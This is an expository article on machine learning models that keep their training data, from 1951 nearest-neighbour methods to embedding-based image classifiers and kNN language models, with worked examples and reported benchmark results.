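# Machine learning models that keep their training data: retrieval, memory, editing and explanation

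## What it means for a model to keep its training data

Most machine learning models need their training data only during training. Training condenses the data into a large set of numbers, and the finished model makes its predictions from those numbers alone. Other models keep the training examples, or material taken from them, and search this collection every time they make a prediction. This is an old idea with many names. Alpaydın (2004), in *Nonparametric Methods*, lists lazy, memory-based, case-based and instance-based learning as labels for the same thing, and people who work on language models usually call it retrieval. Such models range from a few lines of code to systems that search billions of stored items.

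### Training examples, weights and stores

A training example is one item of the data used to train a model. For a program that recognises fruit, it might be a photograph labelled "plum". For a program that predicts text, it is a stretch of text and the word that comes next, so even a modest text collection holds many examples. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) got 103 million examples from 103 million words of Wikipedia.

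A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole data set, often many times. The many tiny adjustments from each example mix with those from every other example, so nobody can point to where a single example is stored in the finished network.

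A store is the collection that a model consults when it predicts. Researchers also call it a datastore, a memory bank or a knowledge base. The most common way to use one is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which finds the k stored examples closest to the new input and combines their labels into a prediction.

### One prediction in full

Suppose a model stores the weight and label of each of five fruits. It then has to name a new fruit that weighs 143 g.

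| Stored fruit | Distance from 143 g |
|---|---|
| 60 g, plum | 83 g |
| 140 g, plum | 3 g |
| 150 g, apple | 7 g |
| 160 g, apple | 17 g |
| 170 g, apple | 27 g |

With k = 1, the model copies the label of the closest fruit, the 140 g plum, and predicts plum. With k = 3, it uses the 140 g plum, the 150 g apple and the 160 g apple, and predicts apple by two votes to one. The prediction changes because the rule for combining neighbours is different, even though the data are the same.

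If we delete the 140 g plum, the closest remaining fruit is the 150 g apple, so k = 1 also gives apple, without any retraining. The deletion moves the one-neighbour rule's boundary between plums and apples from 145 g, halfway between the heaviest plum and the lightest apple, to 105 g, halfway between the 60 g plum and the 150 g apple. The boundary depends on which fruits are currently in the store and is not saved as a number in the model.

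A model that discards its data could do the same task with a threshold. The two plums average 100 g and the three apples 160 g, so the model sets the threshold halfway, at 130 g, and discards the list. It then classifies the new fruit, at 143 g, as an apple. But if the owner of the 140 g plum asks for its removal, the plum can't be taken out of the number 130 directly. Someone has to go back to the original list, leave out the plum and recalculate the threshold, which gives 110 g. This takes seconds for five fruits, but a large neural network would need another training run.

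### Two contrasts

The threshold model is parametric, meaning that it has a fixed number of parameters however much data it is trained on. It would use one number for five fruits or five million. A nonparametric model grows with the data. Despite the name, it can have many parameters, and Raschka's *Machine Learning FAQ* describes their number as potentially infinite. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC) give the size of a k-NN model as proportional to n × d, for n examples with d numbers each. A model can also grow with the data without keeping it. The same slides count a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, as nonparametric if its depth increases with the number of examples, but a finished tree no longer needs those examples.

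An eager learner generalises during training, before it has seen any query, while a lazy learner stores the examples and generalises only when a query arrives. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) describes how lazy learning takes little work when an example comes in but more at every prediction, because the model must compare the new input with the examples it has saved. Adding a sixth fruit takes almost no work, but the model then has one more fruit to check for every later query.

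Many current systems belong to both sides of these distinctions. They combine an eagerly trained neural network, which has a fixed number of weights, with a store that can keep growing after training.

### Encoders and embeddings

Photographs are harder to compare than weights in grams, because shifting a picture of a plum slightly to the left changes the colour values all over the image, even though the plum is the same. Modern systems therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs get nearby lists. The network that produces embeddings is called an encoder.

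*Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version for images. The system runs each labelled image $x_i$ through a trained encoder $\Phi$ and stores the resulting embedding with the image's label $y_i$, as the pair $(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$. To classify a new image, it runs the image through the same encoder and finds the stored embeddings at the smallest cosine distance, a measure that treats two lists of numbers as arrows and compares their directions. The labels of these neighbours then vote on the new image's label. The encoder does not change, so adding an image to the store requires no training. However, the encoder's own weights came from earlier training on a set of images.

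For text, the encoder turns the words so far into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that English speakers expect much the same words after "Dickens is the author of" as after "Dickens wrote", even without knowing what Dickens wrote. A good encoder gives the two phrases nearby embeddings, although they share only one word.

### Language models and perplexity

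A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are all likely next words and "refrigerator" is not. To write whole paragraphs, a system predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. In practice, models often predict tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.

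The usual yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Lower is better. If the model gives the probability $p(w_t \mid c_t)$ to the word $w_t$ that really comes after the context $c_t$, its perplexity over T words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid c_t)\right).$$

If a model gives the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4, which is the same as for a model choosing at random among four equally likely words.

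A language model can use a store in several ways. The kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues mixes the network's next-word probabilities with those of the nearest stored contexts. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds retrieved passages to the model's input before it answers. A limited memory language model, or LMLM, is trained to fetch facts from a store instead of memorising them in its weights.

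### From 1951 to the Tilburg learner

The nearest-neighbour method began in statistics. Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, asked how to decide which of two populations a new observation came from. The standard methods assumed that the populations had a known mathematical shape, such as the bell curve, with only a few parameters left to estimate. For cases where the shape is unknown, Fix and Hodges proposed to pick a number k, take a region around the new observation just large enough to hold k known points, and count how many came from each population. If the two samples are equally large and both kinds of mistake matter equally, this is a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved a bound on the error of the single-neighbour version.

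The idea returned in artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Stanfill and Waltz argued in *Toward memory-based reasoning* (1986) that machine reasoning should be based on recalling specific past episodes. Many researchers at the time assumed instead that an expert's knowledge consists of rules and that a machine should have them too. Searching a large memory for every question takes a lot of computing, so this line of work relied on parallel machines.

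Case-based reasoning developed in parallel, with roots in Roger Schank's theory of how people are reminded of earlier situations. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) name CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale, as the first system that might be called case-based. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. A case contains more than a weight and a label. It might be a patient's whole history, with the diagnosis and the treatment. A typical system adapts the old solution to the new problem instead of copying it, then saves the experience as a new case.

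Aha and colleagues gave the simpler approach a systematic treatment under the name of instance-based learning. Their framework has three parts: a function that measures similarity, a function that uses the similarities to classify, and a procedure that decides which examples to keep. They acknowledged the drawbacks that earlier critics had listed. Keeping every example uses a lot of computing resources, noisy or irrelevant measurements cause errors, and the results depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. The critics also complained that such methods reveal little about the structure of the data, a surprising complaint given the later claim that they are easy to explain. The methods still had practical uses. A power company in New York State, for example, used an instance-based program for its first estimate of electricity demand, which a set of rules then adjusted. The whole system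 was as accurate as the experts and took two minutes instead of their two hours.

The Tilburg memory-based learner, TiMBL, applied the method to language. In *Memory-Based Learning*, Daelemans and van den Bosch (2009) describe learning as storing examples and processing as reasoning by similarity to them. To learn English pronunciation, their method splits the word "booking" into seven examples, one per letter. Each example contains the letter, up to three letters of context on either side, and the sound the letter makes. To pronounce an unfamiliar word, the method looks for the stored letters with the most similar surroundings. They write that rules, statistical models and trained neural networks "forget about the data itself", which is a real loss in language because rare and irregular forms are often a proper part of it rather than noise for a model to smooth away.

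### What an entry in the store can be

Modern papers use the word "memory" for several different things, and treating them alike causes much confusion. The important difference between them is what a single entry consists of.

In some stores, such as the fruit list and TiMBL, each entry is an unaltered training example. The kNN-LM and the image system of Geirhos and colleagues also store individual examples, but with an embedding in place of each original input. Geirhos and colleagues state that their store contains no copies of the images. People can't interpret the embeddings, but each entry comes from exactly one example, so anyone who keeps the originals and a record of which entry came from which example can trace an entry back to its source.

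In other systems, an entry is a fact or a passage taken from the data. RAG systems retrieve passages. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), which introduced the LMLM, builds its database with a program that extracts facts from the training text as triples, such as "Cyrus Vance – office – Secretary of State". *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser format, in which each entry pairs a vector, used only for searching, with a short piece of text copied word for word from a source document. Wikipedia alone yields about 240 million of these entries. A person can read such an entry and look up its source document.

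A learned lookup table differs in that its entries are vectors fitted during training, like any other weight. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), the table has several million key-value pairs, all trainable parameters, and the network uses only the few whose keys best match its current state. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Engram, a module developed at Peking University and the company DeepSeek that finds rows by row number rather than by matching keys. Engram runs the last few tokens of the text through a fixed formula that outputs row numbers, fetches the vectors in those rows, and scales them according to how well they fit the context. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) describes this kind of memory as a table in which each row holds a learned representation.

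The rows of such a table are not training examples, although the table looks like a store and works fast. Every training text that contained a phrase helped to shape that phrase's rows, and unrelated phrases can share a row because there are far more phrases than rows. The table is also parametric, because its size is set in advance. Feldman and colleagues note that nobody can directly inspect or edit such a learned memory. A person can read an entry and trace it to a source only when the entries are kept examples, or facts or passages taken from the data.

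### What people claim for such models

Supporters of stores claim three practical advantages over models that hold everything in their weights.

One is deletion, which people may want because data is private, unsafe or out of date. With a store, they can erase the entry. The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which means removing an example so that the model is the same as one that never had it. The fruit list meets this standard because deleting the 140 g plum leaves the same list as if the plum had never been added. Geirhos and colleagues claim "perfect unlearning" for their image store, and Feldman and colleagues say that users can make their model unlearn a fact by operating directly on its database.

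Keeping the data also makes a model easier to edit. If the 140 g plum turns out to be a small apple, changing one label corrects every later prediction that depends on it. Zamani, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval-Enhanced Machine Learning*, stress the case of news, where facts change faster than anyone can retrain a large model. If the knowledge sits in a separate collection, its maintainers can update it on their own schedule without changing the weights.

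The remaining claim is that these models' predictions are easier to explain. To explain why the one-neighbour model called the 143 g fruit a plum, we can point to the 140 g plum in its stored data. Zamani and colleagues expect predictions that draw on retrieved material to be easier to trace to specific data, often in a form that people can read. For an ordinary neural network, the same explanation requires training data attribution, the attempt to estimate after the fact which training examples caused a given output.

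## Classifying images by comparing them with stored ones

A modern nearest-neighbour image classifier uses an encoder to turn an image into an embedding, finds the nearest embeddings in a labelled store and takes a vote among their labels. *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage* (Nakata, Ng and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built at the Japanese memory-chip company Kioxia. Geirhos and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, later scaled the same design from about a million stored images to a billion. Both teams worked mainly with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for testing.

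### Why comparing pixels fails

A digital picture is already a list of numbers, so the simplest method is to compare pixel values without an encoder. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. According to the Stanford course notes *Image Classification*, a nearest-neighbour classifier that measures the straight-line distance between these lists labels 35.4% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Nakata and colleagues reached 94.4% on the same collection by comparing embeddings from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

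Pixel distance does badly partly because it counts every pixel equally, and most pixels have little to do with the category. In the fruit example, suppose the model also records the serial number on each fruit's sticker. The new 143 g fruit has number 500, the 140 g plum 530 and the 150 g apple 505. The plum was closer by weight alone, at 3 g against 7 g. With both measurements, the plum's distance is $\sqrt{3^2+30^2}\approx 30.1$ and the apple's is $\sqrt{7^2+5^2}\approx 8.6$, so the irrelevant serial number changes the answer to apple. The lighting, the background and the position of the object in a photograph are similarly irrelevant, and they affect thousands of pixels.

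Long lists also cause a problem called the curse of dimensionality. The dimension d is the number of values in each list. A hundred points cover a line from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.01, but covering a ten-dimensional cube just as finely takes $10^{20}$ points, so in high dimensions a store of any realistic size leaves almost all of the space empty.

Distances also become more alike as d grows. Take two random points whose coordinates are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their squared distance is a sum of d terms, each with mean 1/6 and variance 7/180. The mean of the sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, so the relative spread is

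$$\frac{\sqrt{7d/180}}{d/6}\approx\frac{1.18}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

This is 84% for two dimensions and about 2% for 3,072. With 3,072 dimensions, nearly every stored item is about equally far from the query, so "nearest" means very little. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that, under conditions much broader than independent coordinates, the distance to the nearest point approaches the distance to the farthest as the dimension grows. In their experiments, 10 to 15 dimensions could be enough for this.

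Photographs are not random points, however. If the data form tight clusters, a new point can lie much closer to its own cluster than to any other, in any number of dimensions. Extra dimensions make the search easier if they help to separate the categories and harder if they vary for unrelated reasons, as most raw pixels do.

### What a learned embedding changes

The small encoder in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues, 2025) still outputs 384 numbers per image, far more than the 10 to 15 at which distances can start to become less informative. Comparing embeddings works better than comparing pixels mostly because of how training arranges the embeddings. In the DINO method, a program cuts large and small pieces out of the same photograph and adjusts the encoder's weights until the pieces get similar embeddings. After many photographs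 of bicycles, a wheel and a whole bicycle have embeddings that lie close together, although the images share few pixel values. CLIP instead learns by matching pictures to their captions.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on the encoder's training. With ImageNet's training images in the store, an encoder with random weights classified 1.8% of the test images correctly. SIFT, an older, hand-designed method of describing image patches, got 3.1%. The same type of encoder trained with DINO on ImageNet got 68.9%.

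Accuracy also depends on how the encoder was trained. Nakata and colleagues compared two encoders of the same design. The one trained by CLIP's method reached 74.0% on ImageNet, while the other, a masked autoencoder, reached only 26.7%. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, which doesn't require similar pictures to have nearby embeddings. A third encoder was trained on ImageNet's own labels, so its embeddings suited those categories. It did slightly better than CLIP on ImageNet, with 74.9%, but worse on CIFAR-10, with 85.9% against 94.4%.

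Geirhos and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, and took the embeddings from its last layer. An earlier layer may work better, since a different team at Meta found in *Perception Encoder* (2025) that the best embeddings of its own encoder were in the intermediate layers.

### Searching the store

Both systems compare embeddings by cosine distance. For a query embedding $z$ and a stored embedding $z_i$, it is

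$$d_i = 1-\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity. It equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, which makes the distance 0.

With a store the size of ImageNet, a computer can calculate the distance from the query to every entry. It keeps the embeddings as one large table, multiplies the table by the query and picks the k best rows. Nakata and colleagues compared each picture with all 1.28 million entries, which took up 5.3 GB, in about 0.1 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. Turning the picture into an embedding took far longer, and the comparison added only 3.6% to the total time.

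A billion entries of 1,024 four-byte numbers each take up about 4 terabytes, and an exact search through them needs about a trillion multiplications per query. Databases usually avoid comparing a query with every entry by using an index, which divides the space into regions so that the search can skip any region that cannot contain a closer point than the best one so far. But when all entries are at similar distances from the query, the search can rule out hardly any regions. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* reports that a single query then reads almost the whole index, and that a plain scan is usually faster.

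Large systems therefore accept approximate answers. A common technique is to group the stored entries into clusters beforehand. With a billion entries in 30,000 clusters, each cluster holds about 33,000 on average. The search compares the query with the 30,000 cluster centres, then with only the entries in the closest 20 clusters, for a total of about 700,000 comparisons instead of a billion.

Another technique compresses the keys, the embeddings that the search compares. The program cuts each list of 1,024 numbers into 128 groups of eight and replaces each group with the index of the most similar of 256 typical patterns. Each index fits into one byte, so an entry shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 128. The program can use the patterns to estimate distances, and if it has kept the full embeddings, it can then compute exact distances for the best candidates. Geirhos and colleagues used ScaNN, a Google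 library for fast approximate search, for their large stores.

These techniques don't guarantee finding the true nearest neighbour. It may lie just across the border of a cluster that the search skipped, and compression can change the order of two neighbours at almost the same distance. *Nearest Neighbor Queries in Metric Spaces* (1999) describes an early example. For random points in a square, one version of its method found the true nearest neighbour 90% of the time with only about 34 distance calculations. On average, 0.15 points were closer than the one it returned. Such a miss rarely matters in a vote among dozens of neighbours, because the replacement is nearly as close and often has the same label. It matters more to someone who wants to know exactly which stored image was the closest.

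### Four ways to count the votes

The search returns k labelled neighbours in order of distance. The system gives neighbour i a weight $w_i$, adds up the weights for each label and predicts the label with the largest total. Geirhos and colleagues compared four rules for the weights, with the 300-million-parameter version of DINOv2 as the model and ImageNet's training images as the store. In the formulas, $s_i = 1-d_i$ is the cosine similarity, and i = 1 is the nearest neighbour.

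| Rule | Weight of neighbour i | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour only | – | 81.1% |
| Plurality voting | $1$ | 83.2% |
| Distance voting | $\exp(-d_i)$ | 83.3% |
| Softmax voting | $\exp(s_i/\tau)\,/\,\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)$ with $\tau=0.07$ | 83.6% |
| Rank voting | $1/(2+i)$ | 83.6% |

The temperature τ controls how quickly the softmax weights fall as similarity decreases. The paper prints the softmax rule with distance where similarity should be, which would give the farthest neighbours the most weight. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), for example, describes the usual form, which uses similarity.

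Under plurality, distance and softmax voting, accuracy peaked at a fairly small k and then fell, even though the hundredth neighbour still has the right label far more often than chance. Neighbours farther from the query are more likely to have the wrong label, and these rules give them too much weight. With a large enough k, they can outvote the few close neighbours that were right.

Nakata and colleagues published distances that show how little the weights can fall from the nearest neighbour to more distant ones. For one photograph of a partridge, the nearest stored image was at a distance of 0.062 and the tenth at 0.076. Distance voting would give the nearest image only 1.4% more weight than the tenth, and softmax voting 22% more. Rank voting gives the nearest image four times as much weight as the tenth, because it uses only their order. Among 100 neighbours, the ten nearest hold 43%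 of the total weight under rank voting and 10% under plurality voting.

Accuracy with rank voting, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced, levelled off as k grew, falling only from 83.6% to 83.3%. This stability is its main advantage, as softmax voting reached the same peak. Researchers who can try several values of k need rank voting less, and softmax voting has remained common. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, uses softmax voting at a temperature of 0.07 and reports the best result from four values of k, ranging from 10 to 200. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) also uses 0.07 for its neighbour votes. Geirhos and colleagues kept to that value because the other temperatures they tried gave lower accuracy.

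### Comparison with trained classifiers

The usual alternative to a vote is a linear classifier. For each category, it multiplies each number in the embedding by a trained weight and adds up the results, then picks the category with the highest total. On the same DINOv2 embeddings, it reached 86.3% accuracy on ImageNet, 2.7 points higher than the best vote.

The gap was much wider on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs chosen because earlier networks had misclassified them. There the vote got 58.8% and the linear classifier 71.3%. A likely reason is that the linear classifier can learn to ignore the parts of an embedding that do little to identify the category, whereas cosine distance includes them. This would be a milder form of the sticker problem, because an unusual photograph may lie closest to stored images that share its background or texture.

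The vote loses some accuracy but takes little computation to set up. In the experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, training a linear classifier on ImageNet took the equivalent of four days on one graphics processor, while computing the embeddings for a store took an hour and a half on one processor. The store needed about 1,000 times as much space as the linear classifier, but they point out that disks cost very little compared with processors. Their unoptimised search made predictions about half as fast as the linear classifier.

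Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether replacing the simple vote with a more capable model would improve accuracy with the same neighbours. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles text and images, each test picture together with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels. It got 88.5% right, more than the linear classifier. Without the neighbours it got only 69.6%, so the retrieved examples added 18.9 percentage points. A simple vote evidently leaves useful information unused. But when Gemini makes the prediction, nobody can work it out by adding up weights, and every answer also depends on a second large network with its own training data.

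A much smaller reader can also help. In *Memory-Modular Classification*, Kang, Iscen and colleagues (2025) kept a CLIP encoder fixed and trained only an additional attention layer with 6.3 million weights. The layer calculates how much each retrieved item should count and mixes the items into the query's embedding. The system then compares the result with an average embedding for each category. The researchers trained it on four labelled images per ImageNet category, then replaced the whole store with web images and Wikipedia text about new categories. Without further training, the system beat a plain neighbour vote on nine of ten other collections, scoring 86.7% against 72.7% on pictures of pets. The exception was aircraft, where it scored 26.3% against 29.6%. The learned method of reading neighbours seems to mostly carry over to a store with different contents.

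### Adding categories and enlarging the store

Training an ordinary network on new categories tends to damage what it learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nakata and colleagues tested their image store on this problem by introducing the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 five at a time. Averaged over all the stages, the store reached 67.9% accuracy. The best of five methods that retrain the network reached 43.9%, starting from the same encoder. CLIP alone, matching images to category names without a store or retraining, reached 56.6%, so much of the advantage came from leaving a good encoder unchanged.

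Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale. They took a store of images from ImageNet's 1,000 categories and added images from 64 categories that are not in ImageNet. Without further training, the system classified about 87% of new pictures from the added categories correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than 0.04%. The new pictures lay farther from their nearest stored neighbours than ImageNet's own test pictures do, which confirms that they were unlike ImageNet. Similar pictures may still have been in the training data of the encoder, DINOv2, which Meta trained on far more photographs than ImageNet contains.

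A bigger store can also make up for a smaller encoder. Geirhos and colleagues compared three sizes of DINOv2 and found similar accuracy from these combinations:

| Encoder parameters | Images in the store |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 1.28 million |
| 86 million | about 150,000 |
| 300 million | about 70,000 |

With only one stored image per category, 1,000 in all, the largest encoder classified 59% of ImageNet's test images correctly.

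To see whether accuracy would keep rising, the team enlarged the store to about a billion images. Most came from JFT-3B, a huge Google collection. The researchers replaced its original labels with ones generated by ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion parameters. Errors kept falling as the store grew to a billion images, though the largest gains came early, such as when it went from one image per category to ten. The larger store also gave better results than the ImageNet store on five variants of the ImageNet test, including ImageNet-A. DINOv2 needed no further training, but the labels came from a very large trained network, so part of the improvement comes from what that network had learned.

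Storing more images does not always improve accuracy, because some lead to wrong classifications. Geirhos and colleagues pruned their ImageNet store by limiting the influence of images that had proved unreliable as neighbours, which raised accuracy to 84.1%. Nakata and colleagues had earlier removed about 132,500 images with doubtful labels from their store and gained 0.1 to 0.4 points on a cleaned-up test set. Both gains are small, perhaps because voting already limits the effect of a few bad neighbours.

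### Dependence on a fixed encoder

None of these changes to the store affects the encoder, a limitation that Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. If the encoder gives two different objects the same embedding, the search returns the same neighbours for both, and no addition to the store can help the system tell them apart.

Replacing the encoder means recomputing every stored embedding, because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable. Kang and colleagues give this as their main reason for keeping the encoder fixed. At the speed Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report for their small encoder, re-encoding a billion images would take roughly 1,200 GPU-hours, and a larger encoder would take longer. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a successor to DINOv2 with seven billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the largest version in the comparison above. Re-encoding also requires the original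 images, which the store does not contain.

The encoder's weights also carry information from the images it was trained on. If a picture was one of them, deleting it from the store does not remove its influence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raise this objection to the claim of perfect unlearning. They tried to avoid the problem by training an encoder only on abstract shapes and textures drawn by simple programs, so that real photographs were only in the store.

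On ImageNet, the best encoder trained on artificial images got 37.9%. An encoder trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, got 47.3%, and the one trained on ImageNet itself got 68.9%. The artificial images worked better on some narrower tasks. On a collection of flower species, for instance, an encoder trained on them got 75.2%, against 59.5% for Places, possibly because photographs of scenes teach an encoder little about flowers.

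The mistakes help explain the gap on ImageNet. An encoder that has only processed abstract shapes has no basis for treating the face and the hand of a dial as parts of one object. It gives them unrelated embeddings, and the search then returns pictures from another category that have similar-looking parts. The store and the voting method stayed the same in these comparisons, so the 31-point difference between the artificial images and ImageNet came entirely from what the encoder had learned before the store was filled.

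## Predicting the next word from stored text

A language model can pick its next word by a vote among the most similar stored items, much as an image store picks a label. The kNN-LM of Khandelwal and colleagues combines this vote with an ordinary network's prediction, while OLIFANT and infini-gram can predict from stored text alone. Using stored text often lowers perplexity considerably, but researchers who tested kNN-LMs on reasoning, rare words and longer texts found much less benefit.

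### How a kNN-LM makes a prediction

A kNN-LM starts with a trained language model. A program runs this model once over a collection of text and stores an entry for every word $w_i$. The entry's key is $f(c_i)$, the model's embedding of the preceding context $c_i$, and its value is the word itself. For example, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" yields an entry whose key is the embedding of "The capital of France is" and whose value is "Paris". The model's weights don't change.

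To predict the next word of a new context x, the model computes the embedding $f(x)$ and its usual probability $p_{LM}(y \mid x)$ for each possible word y. A search then finds the set $\mathcal{N}$ of the k stored keys closest to $f(x)$, using the squared straight-line distance d. Each neighbour gets the weight exp(−d), and neighbours with the same next word pool their weights:

$$p_{kNN}(y \mid x)=\frac{\sum_{(k_i,v_i)\in\mathcal{N},\;v_i=y}\exp(-d(k_i,f(x)))}{\sum_{(k_i,v_i)\in\mathcal{N}}\exp(-d(k_i,f(x)))}$$

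The last step mixes the two predictions, with a number λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the store counts:

$$p(y \mid x)=\lambda\,p_{kNN}(y \mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{LM}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the search returns three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3.

| Next word in the store | Distance | exp(−distance) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 |
| Paris | 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 |
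| Lyon | 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 |

The store gives Paris a probability of 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91. If the network alone gives Paris 0.40 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.53. A word that none of the neighbours has, such as Marseille, gets zero probability from the store, so its final probability is three quarters of the one the network gave it.

The weight exp(−d) hardly separated near neighbours from far ones in the image stores, but distances in a kNN-LM vary much more. In one example from the paper, a passage about the New Zealand Natives, an 1888 rugby team, broke off after "impact on the", and the actual next word was "development". The network alone gave this word a probability of 0.124. The store contained a sentence about the team's captain that ended in almost the same phrase, and this neighbour received 99.8% of the weight. A sentence about another club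 also ended in "impact on the" but received only 0.012%, which means that its squared distance was greater by about 9.

Khandelwal and colleagues used a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with 247 million weights and embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They fetched 1,024 neighbours for every word. To make this feasible, they grouped the keys into 4,096 clusters, searched only the 32 closest and compressed each key to 64 bytes. Building the index took about two hours on a single processor, after the network had produced the keys for 103 million words of Wikipedia.

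### The results of 2019

The text came from WikiText-103, a standard test for language models at the time. On articles the network had not seen in training, adding the store lowered its perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, a record for this test. The store contained only text the network had already trained on, so the improvement did not come from extra information. Eight neighbours were enough to beat earlier models, and perplexity kept falling as the researchers fetched more. Distant neighbours do little harm here because the weights fall steeply with distance, whereas most of the image votes got worse with too many neighbours.

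The researchers then asked whether a store could replace training. They trained one network on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another of the same design on about 3 billion. They then gave the first network a store made from all 3 billion tokens.

| Training text | Store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | none | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | none | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

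Looking up text in the larger collection worked better than training on it, and a store of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the network trained on all 3 billion. The best value of λ rose with the size of the store. The 2019 comparison used networks of a single, small size, and a larger network might have gained more from training on the full collection.

A store can also help a network predict an unfamiliar kind of text, though less than training on that text does. A network trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on a collection of books. Adding a store of other books and raising λ to 0.65 lowered this to 20.47, while a network trained on books reached 11.89 without a store. The Wikipedia network encoded the books with weights fitted to encyclopedia articles, and a fixed encoder limits a text store much as it limits an image store.

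### Why the store helps a network that has already seen the text

The store may help because it keeps details of the training text that the network forgets. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by training a second network without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising the examples. The second network memorised the training text perfectly but had a poor perplexity of 28.59 on new text. Mixing its predictions with those of the original network improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. So besides memorising the text, the model needs embeddings that place a new context near the right old ones, and the second network's embeddings were apparently worse.

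*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) found that much of the gain has little to do with the stored examples. In the last layer of a Transformer, an attention stage gathers information from the earlier words, and a feed-forward stage then processes the result. The network's prediction uses the output of the feed-forward stage, but the keys in the store are taken from its input. A kNN-LM therefore combines predictions based on two different representations of the context.

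To measure how much this matters, they removed the store and trained a small table in its place, with one vector for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The table made its own prediction from the output of the attention stage, and they mixed this with the network's usual prediction. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with about 19.1 with the full store. They estimated that the table recovered about 55% of the store's gain. Adding more vectors per token didn't consistently improve the results further. The gain from the store, however, grew almost in proportion to the share of its 150 million entries that they kept, so individual examples seem to contribute something that the small table can't.

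Xu and colleagues were also surprised to find that an approximate search gave better predictions than an exact one. Perplexity was 19.17 with approximate neighbours and distances, and 19.74 when both were exact. This seems to conflict with Khandelwal and colleagues, who had earlier found that exact distances lowered perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. The conflict mostly disappears when Xu and colleagues choose the best temperature for the neighbours' weights in each case. With the full store, exact distances then help slightly, but approximate neighbours still beat exact ones. They suspect that the small errors in the search keep the model from relying too closely on text it has already trained on.

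Another possible explanation for the kNN-LM's advantage was a limit in the network's last step. This step turns a list of about a thousand numbers into probabilities for tens of thousands of words, so it cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. A store might get around this limit, known as the softmax bottleneck. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, ruled this explanation out. For each prediction of a kNN-LM, they searched for an input to the last step that would make the network produce nearly the same probabilities. The inputs they found gave a perplexity of 16.76, about the same as the kNN-LM's 16.92 and far better than the network's own 20.13. The last step could therefore produce the better predictions, but the earlier layers did not give it the inputs it needed.

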